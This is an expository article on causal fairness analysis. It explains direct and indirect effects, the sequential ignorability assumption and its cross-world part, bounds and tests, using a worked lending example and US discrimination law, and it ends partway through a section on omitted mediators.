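# Sequential ignorability in causal fairness analysis, and what happens as mediators are added

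## Splitting a disparity into direct and indirect effects

Causal fairness analysis is a set of statistical methods for working out why a decision favours one group over another. A person or a computer program may make the decision, which could be whether to offer someone a loan, a job or a university place, or a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The groups differ in a protected attribute, which is the characteristic, such as race or sex, whose effect on the decision is being studied. Comparing success rates can show that a disparity exists. Causal fairness analysis also tries to divide the disparity among the routes by which the attribute could have produced it, usually by separating a direct effect on the decision from an indirect effect that passes through intermediate characteristics such as income or education.

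If a lender approves 44% of applicants from one group and 26% from another, the gap is 18 percentage points. The protected attribute A is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, and the decision Y is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Part of the gap may arise because applicants in the second group have lower incomes, more debt or shorter credit histories on average, and the lender refuses applicants with weak financial profiles regardless of group. Part may arise because the lender treats applicants with the same profile differently depending on their group. The approval rates are consistent with either explanation or any mixture of the two. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that purely statistical measures of disparity cannot distinguish between causal mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

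### Causal graphs and potential outcomes

Researchers usually begin by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The lender's graph has an arrow from group membership A to the decision Y. It also has a path A → M → Y, because group membership affects the applicant's financial profile M, which in turn affects the decision. A variable like M, which lies on a path from A to the outcome, is called a mediator. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them move together even if neither influences the other. For instance, an applicant's age may affect both savings and the lender's willingness to grant a thirty-year loan. C stands for measured background covariates of this kind.

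A confounder can hide discrimination completely. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) describe a hypothetical employer in a place where the law forbids discrimination against people with criminal convictions. In their made-up data, nearly all the men and very few of the women have a conviction, and the employer prefers men. The employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, so it looks fair, even slightly lenient. If convictions were assigned at random, regardless of sex, the same hiring rule would accept 3.5% of applicants with a conviction and 12.5% of those without. The raw figures hide this difference because sex affects both convictions and hiring, and the employer's preference for men offsets its bias against applicants with convictions.

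The standard example of a mediator is department choice in Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives admission rates of 44% for men and 34% for women, but within departments the rates were about the same. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Comparing people within departments uses the same arithmetic as adjusting for a confounder, but it removes part of A's effect rather than an association that A did not cause. Only the causal graph, which the analyst has to supply, shows whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder.

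Statisticians define effects using potential outcomes, the values a variable would take if someone set other variables to stated values. Y(1) is the decision an applicant would receive with A set to 1, and Y(0) is the decision with A set to 0. M(1) and M(0) are the financial profiles the applicant would have in those two cases. Y(a, m) is the decision with A set to a and the profile set to m. We observe only one of Y(0) and Y(1) for each applicant, so any causal effect compares an observed outcome with one that never happened.

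Potential outcomes can also be nested. Y(1, M(0)) is the decision an applicant would receive if the lender treated them as a member of group 1 but their financial profile were what it would have been in group 0. The direct and indirect effects both depend on this value, but it can't be observed for any applicant, because A would have to be both 0 and 1 at once.

### Four effects

In the table, E means the average over the population of applicants.

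| Effect | Formula | Meaning for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | Change in the approval rate from switching A and letting the profile change with it |
| Controlled direct effect | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | Change from switching A when every applicant has the same profile m |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | Change from switching A when each applicant keeps their own profile from group 0 |
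| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] | Change from moving each applicant's profile from its group 0 value to its group 1 value, with A held at 1 |

The lender's gap, 26% minus 44%, equals the total effect only if A and Y have no common cause. Suppose for now that they have none. A person with A set to 1 has the profile M(1), so Y(1) is the same thing as Y(1, M(1)), and likewise Y(0) is Y(0, M(0)). Adding and subtracting the nested term Y(1, M(0)) then gives

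E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))].

The total effect equals the natural direct effect plus the natural indirect effect. This follows from the definitions, so it holds whatever the lender does. Estimating the nested term from data is harder and relies on sequential ignorability, an assumption about hidden common causes.

The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. Pearl (2013) explains why in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001. An analyst can block the path through M by holding M fixed, but holding a variable fixed cannot block the direct path. The controlled direct effect can also vary with the chosen profile. For example, a lender might approve every applicant with an excellent profile and discriminate only among those with marginal profiles.

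Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. If the patient takes the drug but their aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, the drug has no effect, so the natural direct effect is zero. If their aspirin is fixed at a positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

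Pearl's indirect effect differs from the one in the table because he holds A at its starting value while the mediator changes, which gives E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]. His direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, but not in general. In the aspirin example, both are zero (assuming aspirin does nothing on its own), although the drug cures the patient. Nabi and Shpitser use the table's version, which makes the two effects always add up to the total.

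Whether the mediator is held at its group 0 or group 1 value matters when the subject is discrimination. Suppose a lender overlooks a short credit history in group 0 but refuses anyone in group 1 who has one, and an applicant would have a long history in group 0 and a short one in group 1. Switching A while keeping the long history changes nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero and the whole refusal is counted as an indirect effect, even though the lender applies a harsher rule to group 1. If the analyst had instead held the history at its group 1 value while switching A, the refusal would have been counted as a direct effect. When the lender's treatment of a profile can depend on the applicant's group, a small natural direct effect does not rule out discrimination.

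### Why the routes matter

Fairness researchers want the split because most people object to some routes more than others. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which a US appeals court said the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same." Pearl takes the last clause to mean that qualifications are held where they were, and so to describe the natural direct effect.

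*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) distinguishes changing only the attribute from changing it along with the variables it would have affected. It favours the second approach where race is a social construct that shapes the other variables. Holding the applicant's income fixed is an example of the first approach. Under the second, income changes too, so the result is closer to a total effect.

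The two effects also have different remedies. To remedy a direct effect, the lender must change how it reads applications. An indirect effect through income has causes in schools and labour markets, and the lender can shrink it only by giving income less weight. The split also helps predict what a reform would achieve. Pearl considers a ban on asking job applicants their sex. If employers can't infer it some other way, any difference in hiring that remains under the ban must be indirect. The lender's equivalent would be to process every application as if it came from group 0, and the remaining gap would be Pearl's version of the indirect effect.

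A single indirect effect is often too coarse, because it can combine mediators that justify a disparity with mediators that don't. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, a construction firm is hiring, and applicants' sex affects both how many children they have and how well they do on a strength test. Nabi and Shpitser consider the test a reasonable requirement for building work but the number of children an unacceptable reason to reject someone, although both are mediators. The strength test would also be hard to defend for an accounting job. Binkyte and colleagues call mediators that can justify a disparity "explaining variables" and those that cannot, such as home address, "proxies".

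A path-specific effect is the part of the effect of A that travels along chosen routes in the graph. Suppose the lender looks at neighbourhood N and debt D, neither of which affects the other, and suppose that only the route through debt is acceptable. The unfair part of the gap is then

E[Y(1, N(1), D(0)) − Y(0, N(0), D(0))].

The attribute A switches from 0 to 1 on the direct route and on the route through neighbourhood, while debt keeps the value it would have had in group 0. If the analyst declares every route unfair, debt switches too and the formula gives the total effect. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner and colleagues, sets the corresponding standard for a single person by requiring that the decision stay the same when the attribute and everything downstream of it change.

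Nabi and Shpitser propose training prediction models so that the unfair path-specific effect is close to zero. They make predictions from a "fair world", the probability distribution that most closely resembles the real data while keeping the unfair effect within set bounds. In a dataset of 48,842 people's incomes, they treated the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status as unfair. They estimated that a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as great if her sex and marital status had been as they would be for a man. Keeping that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 cut the model's accuracy from 82% to 72%. Removing sex from the inputs kept the accuracy at 82%, but the unfair effect could still reach the prediction through marital status.

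Part of that loss comes from averaging over the mediators, which discards information specific to each person. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) try to keep more of this information in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, a preprint of work that Chiappa published in 2019. They call a decision fair to an individual if it matches the one that person would have received had the attribute been different only along the unfair paths. Their method estimates how far a person's mediators depart from the model's predictions, recalculates the mediators with A set to its baseline value on the unfair paths, and bases the decision on the corrected values. An applicant whose income is unusually high for their group still gets credit for it. The correction is only as good as the model, since nobody observes what the person's income would have been with the baseline value.

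Neither method can determine which causal paths are unfair. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, leave that decision to policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and the public.

### The rough match with discrimination law

Plečko and Bareinboim connect the routes to two doctrines of US law. The disparate treatment doctrine forbids using the protected attribute in the decision, and they link it to the direct effect. The disparate impact doctrine covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group, though a defendant may defend such a practice as a business necessity. In their approach, an analyst measures the disparity along each route, sets aside the routes that business necessity excuses, and counts the rest as discriminatory.

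Disparate impact differs from the indirect effect. As *Mind the Gap* (2024) points out, the doctrine may reach disparities of any kind, including those due to confounding. Disparate treatment also matches the direct effect loosely, because "direct" only means "not through the mediators in the graph." If the lender weighs collateral but the analyst has no data on it, its influence is counted in the direct effect, and a neutral criterion looks like disparate treatment. Conversely, if a lender adopts a postcode rule to keep one group out, the discrimination is intentional even though its effect runs through a mediator.

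The law can also change while the causal graph stays the same. Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing the test, effective July 21, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Bureau holds that the Act does not permit such tests but that other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, do, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. On that reading, an indirect effect could count against a lender in a mortgage case but be irrelevant for a car loan. *Trump Administration Sued Over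 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the change on October 29.

### What an "effect of race" means

All of these definitions involve switching A from 0 to 1, but when A is race, scholars disagree about what the switch would change. If race is a bodily trait fixed at conception, schooling, income and credit history come after it and may be mediators, while the parents' earlier wealth is upstream. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceived race instead, so that the cause is what a decision-maker believes on first encountering the applicant. The applicant's income and credit history already exist by then, so they are upstream of A. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*,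 warns against using this version of A in a graph that still has qualifications as a mediator, since an employer's perception today cannot have caused the qualifications an applicant already holds. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which a researcher can vary; on that view, neighbourhood or class may be part of A rather than upstream or downstream of it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, doubts that a counterfactual switch can detect discrimination at all without a moral theory of what fair treatment requires. Weinberger replies that once a society has settled which categories it protects, such tests can still show whether people in them are treated worse. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, raise a related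 problem for perceived race. They cite experiments in which stereotypically Black names prompted beliefs about class and criminal record, so an analyst who holds those beliefs fixed may be removing part of the effect under study. The same income data can therefore be a mediator, a background covariate or a component of race, depending on how an analysis of the lender defines race.

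## What sequential ignorability requires

To split the lender's 18-point gap, an analyst needs the nested approval rate E[Y(1, M(0))], which combines group 1's treatment with group 0's profiles. Sequential ignorability is an assumption that lets the analyst work out this rate from the profiles of real applicants and the decisions they received. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) gives a widely used version with three parts.

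| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Condition on A | {Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given C |
| Condition on M | Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and C |
| Positivity | P(A = a given C) > 0 and P(M = m given A = a and C) > 0 |

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and "given" means "among people who share the same value of". Each of a and a′ can be 0 or 1, and the statements must hold for every profile m and every value of C.

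The condition on A means that, among applicants with the same background covariates, group membership is unrelated both to the profile an applicant would have in either group and to the decision they would get with any given profile. Suppose that, for historical reasons, most of group 1 lives in a region where wages are low and the bank's branches are strict with everyone. If C leaves out region, the condition fails, and part of the 18 points is due to region.

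The condition on M means that, among applicants in the same group with the same covariates, the profile is as good as random. Applicants with strong profiles and applicants with weak ones would be approved at the same rate if the lender saw identical finances from all of them. The condition fails if careful people save more and submit better paperwork, and the lender rewards good paperwork. The analyst would then attribute some of the effect of paperwork to savings.

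Positivity means that every combination of group, covariates C and profile occurs. If nobody under 30 in group 1 had a strong profile, the data would not show how the lender treats such people. Positivity also fails if C includes postcode and some postcodes have residents from only one group.

Because a and a′ can differ, the condition on M combines two assumptions. When both are 1, the profiles of people in group 1 must be unrelated to how the lender would treat them at any given profile. When a is 0 and a′ is 1, the actual profiles of people in group 0 must be unrelated to how the lender would have treated them as members of group 1. Statisticians call this second assumption cross-world independence because it links potential outcomes from two situations that can't both occur. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, list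 the single-world and cross-world assumptions separately and consider the cross-world one the most controversial.

C may contain only variables that A does not affect. The epidemiologist James Robins had earlier used the name "sequential ignorability" for a weaker assumption, which also allows adjustment for variables that A does affect. *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) reports that Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson object to the newer use of the name for this reason.

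### From the assumption to a formula

In their proof, Imai and colleagues rewrite the nested approval rate step by step until it contains only observable quantities. The lines below show the proof for applicants with C = c, shortened to c in the formulas. Each line equals E[Y(1, M(0)) | c].

1. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, c] × P(M(0) = m | c). This sorts applicants by the profile they would have in group 0 and averages over the profiles.
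2. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, A = 0, c] × P(M(0) = m | c). By the condition on A, the first factor is the same among actual members of group 0 as among everyone.
3. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | A = 0, c] × P(M(0) = m | c). By cross-world independence, M(0) = m can drop out of the first factor.
4. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1, c] × P(M(0) = m | A = 0, c). The condition on A, used twice, moves the first factor to group 1 and the second to group 0.
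5. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(1) = m, A = 1, c] × P(M(0) = m | A = 0, c). The single-world part of the condition on M lets the analyst look at group 1 applicants who actually have profile m.
6. Σₘ E[Y | M = m, A = 1, c] × P(M = m | A = 0, c). Observed values replace potential ones.

The last step relies on consistency, the assumption that a group 1 applicant who has profile m receives the decision Y(1, m). The first step also relies on a version of consistency, because a profile must have the same effect however the applicant acquired it. A lender that trusts savings from wages more than an equal sum from a relative could violate this. Positivity ensures that the averages in the last line exist.

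Averaging over the covariates gives the mediation formula, which Pearl first derived from a different set of assumptions:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_c Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m, C = c] × P(M = m | A = 0, C = c) × P(C = c).

Suppose a lender's applicants have either a weak profile (M = 0) or a strong one (M = 1), and there are no covariates to adjust for. The analyst takes group 1's approval rate for each profile and weights it by the share of group 0 with that profile.

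| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a strong profile | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Approval rate, weak profile | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Approval rate, strong profile | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Overall approval rate | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The nested approval rate is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. The natural direct effect is 0.34 − 0.44 = −0.10, and the natural indirect effect is 0.26 − 0.34 = −0.08. With a two-valued mediator, the indirect effect is also the product of two differences. Group 1's share of strong profiles is 0.2 lower, and a strong profile raises approval in group 1 by 0.4, so the product is −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08.

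So 10 of the 18 points come from the lender treating similar applicants differently, and 8 come from the difference in profiles. If the assumption is false, 0.34 is still a correctly weighted average of approval rates, but it may not be the rate anyone would have experienced.

### A hidden background cause

In the simplest case, the assumption fails because an unmeasured cause U affects both the mediator and the decision but is unrelated to A. Carefulness could be such a cause, if both groups are equally careful. If 50% of group 1 applicants with strong profiles are approved and 10% of those with weak profiles are, the mediation formula treats the whole 40-point difference as the effect of the profile.

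Suppose instead that it is all due to paperwork, so that improving a group 1 applicant's finances would change nothing. Giving members of group 1 their group 0 profiles would then leave their approval rate at 26%. The indirect effect would be zero and the direct effect −0.18, although the figures in the table would be the same.

If the analyst can find a measure of carefulness, they can fix this by adding it to C, since A does not affect carefulness. The condition on M then needs to hold only among people who are equally careful.

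### A confounder that A affects

That remedy doesn't work for a post-treatment confounder L, which A affects and which affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, group membership may affect who gets a university degree, and a degree may both raise an applicant's income and impress the lender directly. If the analyst leaves L out, it confounds profile and approval just as carefulness does. If the analyst measures L, the condition on M may hold among applicants with the same education, but the natural effects still aren't identified.

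This is because the nested decision Y(1, M(0)) depends on both L(1) and L(0). The lender treats the applicant as a member of group 1, so the degree that influences the lender directly is the one the applicant would have in group 1, L(1). The applicant's profile is the one they would have in group 0, which depends on L(0). The analyst therefore needs to know how often each combination of L(0) and L(1) occurs in the same person, but only one of the two can be observed for any person.

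Suppose 60% of applicants would have a degree in group 0 and 40% would in group 1. People with degrees nearly always have strong profiles, people without them almost never do, and the lender approves group 1 applicants only if they have both a degree and a strong profile. The nested approval rate is then roughly the share of people who would have a degree in both groups. If everyone who would get a degree in group 1 would also get one in group 0, this is about 40%. If no one would get a degree in both groups, it is about zero. We could not determine which rate is right even with perfect records of every applicant's education.

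Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, in general, natural effects can't be worked out when there is such a confounder, even a measured one, without further assumptions, as Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser recount. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe some assumptions that would be enough. One is a linear model, in which A changes everyone's L by the same amount, so a person's L(0) determines their L(1). Another is that everyone keeps the same rank, so that the person with the most schooling in one group would still have the most in the other. Andrews and Didelez knew of no practical application of the rank condition, and it would be hard to believe if discrimination in schools affected some pupils much more than others.

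Even in the linear case, L makes the split between direct and indirect effects harder to interpret. The direct effect includes the path from A through L straight to the decision, and the indirect effect includes the path from A through L and then M. A lender that rewards degrees would therefore appear to discriminate directly.

Studies of race have particular trouble ruling out post-treatment confounders, because race can affect so much of a person's life. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Black and white populations in Louisiana's industrial corridor, examined whether air pollution mediated racial differences in outcomes. The paper acknowledges that long-standing racialization may have introduced factors it did not control for. It considers the other confounding assumptions satisfied because it checked for significant associations among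 race, mediator and outcome. That check can't rule out confounding, since a hidden common cause would also produce significant associations.

### Confounding across two worlds

Andrews and Didelez show that cross-world independence can fail even when there are no post-treatment confounders, though researchers often treat the two conditions as equivalent. In their hypothetical example, A is knee replacement surgery, M is walking speed and Y is quality of life. A gene damages the natural knee joint and slows walking, but surgery removes the joint and with it the gene's effect on speed. The same gene makes surgical wounds scar badly, which lowers quality of life but does not affect walking.

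Without surgery, the gene affects walking speed but has no separate effect on quality of life, while with surgery it affects quality of life but not walking speed. It therefore does not confound the two variables in either situation, and an analyst who studied either group would see the true effect of walking speed. But the gene links M(0), speed without surgery, to Y(1, m), quality of life with surgery, and the natural direct effect combines these two quantities.

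In a lending version, family connections might help people in group 0 get well-paid jobs but do nothing for the careers of people in group 1. The lender might also ask only group 1 applicants for a personal reference, which well-connected people can easily supply. Connections would then affect profiles in group 0 and approvals in group 1, so no comparison within either group would reveal a problem.

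Andrews and Didelez calculated the mediation formula's error in 327,680 versions of the knee example. With a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the largest error in the direct effect was about 4 percentage points, though in relative terms the discrepancy was almost 70%. With a continuous score, the largest error was about three standard deviations of the score's unexplained variation. The errors were largest when the gene changed how strongly surgery and walking speed combined to affect quality of life. These figures depend on the ranges they considered plausible for one invented gene, so they can't be used as estimates for lending.

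Whether a causal graph rules out this kind of confounding depends on the model used to interpret it. In Pearl's model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, and the error terms are independent. M(0) then depends only on M's error and Y(1, m) only on Y's, so the two are independent even though they belong to different worlds. Robins's model requires independence only among potential outcomes with the same value of A. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that Pearl's model is a special case of Robins's, with the cross-world restrictions added. Two analysts can therefore draw the same arrows between A, M and Y, with no confounders, and disagree about whether the mediation formula applies.

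### Pearl's conditions and Robins's alternative

Pearl's 2001 conditions are nearly equivalent to those of Imai and colleagues. Pearl requires a set of covariates, unaffected by A or M, such that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′) among people with the same covariate values. The analyst must also be able to determine the distributions of Y(a, m) and M(a′) separately, through experiments or by adjusting for confounders. Imai and colleagues show that their assumption implies Pearl's. The two are equivalent in the usual case where A is random given C and the analyst wants the indirect effect both with A held at 0 and with A held at 1.

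They differ more in how an analyst would defend them. Imai and colleagues think their version is easier to interpret because it amounts to M being randomly assigned among people with the same A and C. Pearl thinks people can judge independence between counterfactuals only by translating it into a causal structure. The random-assignment reading is easier to explain to a bank or a court, but it makes the cross-world part easy to overlook. In the example of family connections, profiles would look as good as random within each group to an analyst who checked only that group's own approvals.

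Robins's version, as Imai and colleagues describe it, allows the analyst to adjust for L. It requires only that Y(a, m) be independent of M(a) among people with the same A, C and L. If the data include education, this is much easier to believe than a condition that forbids adjusting for it. The analyst can then estimate controlled direct effects, but needs a further assumption to get natural ones. Robins's choice is that there is no interaction between A and M:

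Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) = B.

B can differ from person to person, but each person's B must be the same at every m. The natural direct effect is then the average of B, whichever profile the applicant keeps.

This is a severe restriction when the decision is yes or no. For an applicant whom the lender would approve in group 0 but refuse in group 1, B is −1. Since B is the same for both profiles, the lender would approve this person in group 0 even with a weak profile and refuse them in group 1 even with a strong one. So the profile would make no difference to anyone who suffers direct discrimination. A lender that discriminates only among marginal applicants violates this restriction. In the table, the approval gap between groups is 10 points for both profiles, but equal averages don't show that the gap is constant for each person.

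Petersen, Sinisi and van der Laan called Robins's condition "very restrictive and unrealistic" and proposed a weaker one in 2006. They require only that the average direct effect at profile m be the same for people who would naturally have that profile as for everyone with the same covariates. The direct effect can still vary between individuals, though Imai and colleagues find the condition hard to interpret in practice. The condition would fail if, for example, the people who end up with weak profiles were also the ones the lender would treat most harshly as members of group 1.

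### What experiments and data can establish

Assigning A by lottery guarantees the condition on A but not the condition on M, because M itself is not randomly assigned. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, who randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The mediator was how much the students cared about public order, and the outcome was their tolerance for the Klan. Whichever report they saw, conservative students may have cared more about order and, in some cases, also been more sympathetic to the Klan. Rene, Linero and Slate (2021), in *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data*, make the same point about a randomised trial of a job-search seminar. The trial did not randomise the mediator,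 which was participants' confidence in their job search, so the condition on M requires what they call the "uncheckable assertion" that the data include every common cause.

Randomising the mediator as well would identify the approval rate for each combination of group and profile, averaged over everyone, and therefore the controlled direct effects. It would not identify the natural direct effect, which depends on the approval rate among people who would naturally have had profile m in group 0, because randomisation replaces the profiles people would have had. Pearl's theorem for experiments therefore includes the cross-world condition even when the researcher can randomise both variables. Andrews and Didelez explain that checking the condition directly would require observing each person under one value of A, restoring everything to its original state, and observing them again under the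 other value. This is rarely possible when A is a medicine, and impossible when A is lifelong membership of a race.

Observational data can't fill the gap. Imai and colleagues show this with a linear model in which A is random:

M = α₂ + β₂A + ε₂
Y = α₃ + β₃A + γM + ε₃

The indirect effect is β₂γ. The data determine β₂, but the association between M and Y within a group mixes the effect γ with any correlation between the error terms ε₂ and ε₃, which hidden common causes would create. An analyst can choose any value of γ, subtract γM from Y, and treat the remainder as the direct effect plus error, and the model will fit the data equally well. Therefore, as long as A affects M, the sharp bounds on the indirect effect, meaning the narrowest range the data and the remaining assumptions allow, run from minus infinity to plus infinity. Assuming that the two error terms are uncorrelated gives a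 single answer, and a sensitivity analysis can vary that correlation to see how the answer changes.

The range is finite when the decision is yes or no, but it is still wide. The table applies the published formulas to the lender's figures.

| Assumptions | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequential ignorability | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Everything except cross-world independence | −0.34 to 0.16 | −0.34 to 0.16 |
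| The condition on A, without the condition on M | −0.44 to 0.56 | −0.74 to 0.26 |

In every row the two effects must add up to −0.18. In the last row, the data are consistent with any nested approval rate from 0% to 100%. Imai and colleagues note that, with a binary mediator and outcome, the range for the indirect effect always includes zero if the analyst makes no assumption about M.

The middle row uses a formula by Robins and Richardson, which Andrews and Didelez reproduce. It allows a nested approval rate of 10% to 60%. The rate would be 60% if everyone whom the lender would approve in group 1 with a strong profile had a strong profile in group 0, and everyone whom it would approve in group 1 with a weak profile had a weak profile in group 0. Breum and colleagues show that, with a single mediator, these bounds are never wider than bounds that assume only that A is random, though they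 can be wider than necessary. For this lender, even if we accept everything except the cross-world claim, we can't tell whether the direct effect harms or helps group 1.

*Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2024) shows how to test parts of the assumption using instruments, which are variables that affect A or M but have no other connection to the outcome. Suppose some applicants received a government bonus for savers. Among people with equal savings, those who reached that level without the bonus are probably more careful. If carefulness matters to the lender, bonus recipients will have a lower approval rate than others with the same savings. Finding no such difference is evidence against a hidden common cause, unless opposing influences cancel out exactly.

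Huber and colleagues' test performed reasonably well in simulations with several thousand observations, and it did not reject the assumptions when they applied it to a sequence of Slovak employment programmes. But they point out that natural effects need somewhat stronger conditions than the test covers. The test also requires an instrument for A, and it is hard to think of one for race.

*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a joint test of two hypotheses, that the mediator and outcome have no hidden common causes and that there is no direct effect. If both hold, and nothing else confounds A and Y, people with the same mediator value should have the same average outcome whatever their group. The lender's data would fail this test, because approval rates differ by 10 points between groups among applicants with the same profile.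 The failure could be due to discrimination, a hidden cause or both, and the test can't distinguish between these, as the analysis needs to do.

Nabi and Benkeser consider conditions under which cross-world independence would not be needed. They imagine a baseline marker, unaffected by A, that shows which mediator value each person would have at the reference value of A. In one of their examples, a programme chlorinates drinking water and the mediator is faecal contamination at the tap. An upstream source of contamination might serve as the marker if it always contaminated the tap water without chlorine. For the lender, the marker would have to be a trait that group membership does not affect and that determines whether someone would have a strong profile in group 0. Nobody without the trait could have a strong profile in either group. The analyst could test some of these requirements if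 the data included the trait, but it is hard to imagine a trait that determines a person's finances so completely. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

### Why the condition on A is doubtful for race and sex

A medical trial can meet the condition on A by assigning treatment at random, but nobody can randomly assign race or sex, so a fairness analysis has to defend this condition too. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, because of earlier social and historical processes. A child's race and their family's wealth at birth have common causes in the past, and that wealth can affect a loan application decades later. Leaving it out of the analysis could therefore exaggerate the effect of race.

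One response is to treat nearly everything as a consequence of race. The same review quotes Kaufman and Cooper's view that a person's social, physiological and psychological status are all "downstream of the exposure in a racially stratified society". This makes the condition on A easier to defend, because fewer variables are left that could confound A. But the condition on M becomes harder to defend, because schooling, neighbourhood and anything else that affects both finances and approval become post-treatment confounders. An analyst who instead places these variables upstream of race can adjust for them, but must measure all the ones that matter.

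Sex is more plausibly random, since conception assigns it more or less independently of the parents' wealth. That would support the condition on A in a study of everyone born in a given year. The support is weaker in a study of loan applicants, because men and women may differ in what leads them to apply.

Researchers can randomise perceived race or sex. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* cites studies that vary the race of fictitious patients to see whether clinicians treat them differently, and says an intervention also seems conceivable for race on job applications. A researcher could send the lender fictitious applications with randomly assigned group membership, and the condition on A would hold by design. But the researcher would also write the applicants' financial profiles, so group membership could not affect them. The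 experiment would measure controlled direct effects for the chosen profiles, but it would not test the 8 points that the mediation formula attributes to the profiles.

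## Why many mediators and many upstream causes make the assumption harder to defend

A credit score summarises years of borrowing and repayment, so many things can affect it. Suppose an analyst treats the score as the only mediator M between group membership and the lender's decision. The condition on M concerns whether a cause of the score also affects the decision other than through the score, and whether group membership affects that cause. It does not require the analyst to know every cause of the score.

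| Cause of the score | Another route to the decision? | Does A affect it? | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clerical errors at the credit bureau | No | No | Nothing |
| Access to a cheap credit card | No | Yes | Nothing, because it is a step on the path from A to M |
| Carefulness | Yes, through paperwork | No | Measure it and add it to C |
| Income | Yes, because the lender checks it | Yes | Measuring it is not enough |

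Clerical errors help because they make scores differ between people who are otherwise alike, which lets the analyst see how the lender responds to the score itself. Income alone is enough to break the assumption, while a hundred causes like clerical errors would not break it. A long list of causes is a problem because the analyst has to make a separate argument about each one, and one wrong argument can be enough to bias the result.

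The analyst doesn't always have to measure the cause itself. If carefulness affects the lender's decision only through paperwork, a good measure of paperwork is enough, provided that neither A nor the score affects paperwork.

Measuring more upstream causes makes the condition on M easier to believe but makes positivity harder to satisfy. Ten yes-or-no covariates divide applicants into 1,024 types, and the data must contain members of both groups, with the full range of scores, in every type. Adding mediators causes the same difficulty, because ten yes-or-no mediators have 1,024 possible profiles, and each must occur in both groups.

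### An omitted mediator becomes a confounder

Income is also a mediator, since group membership affects it and the lender looks at it. If the analyst treats only the score as the mediator, income becomes a post-treatment confounder L, because it also affects the score.

Suppose a lender ignored credit scores and decided on income alone. It would still approve people with good scores more often, because people with higher incomes miss fewer payments and so have better scores. Group 1 would have lower scores because its incomes are lower. An analyst without income data would therefore find an indirect effect through the score, even though raising everyone's score would not change any decision.

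As with any post-treatment confounder, measuring income is not enough. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, point out that adjusting for income also blocks the path from A through income to the score. The analyst can then estimate only the effect that reaches the score without passing through income. If the groups' scores differ only because their incomes differ, this effect is zero, even if the lender relies heavily on scores.

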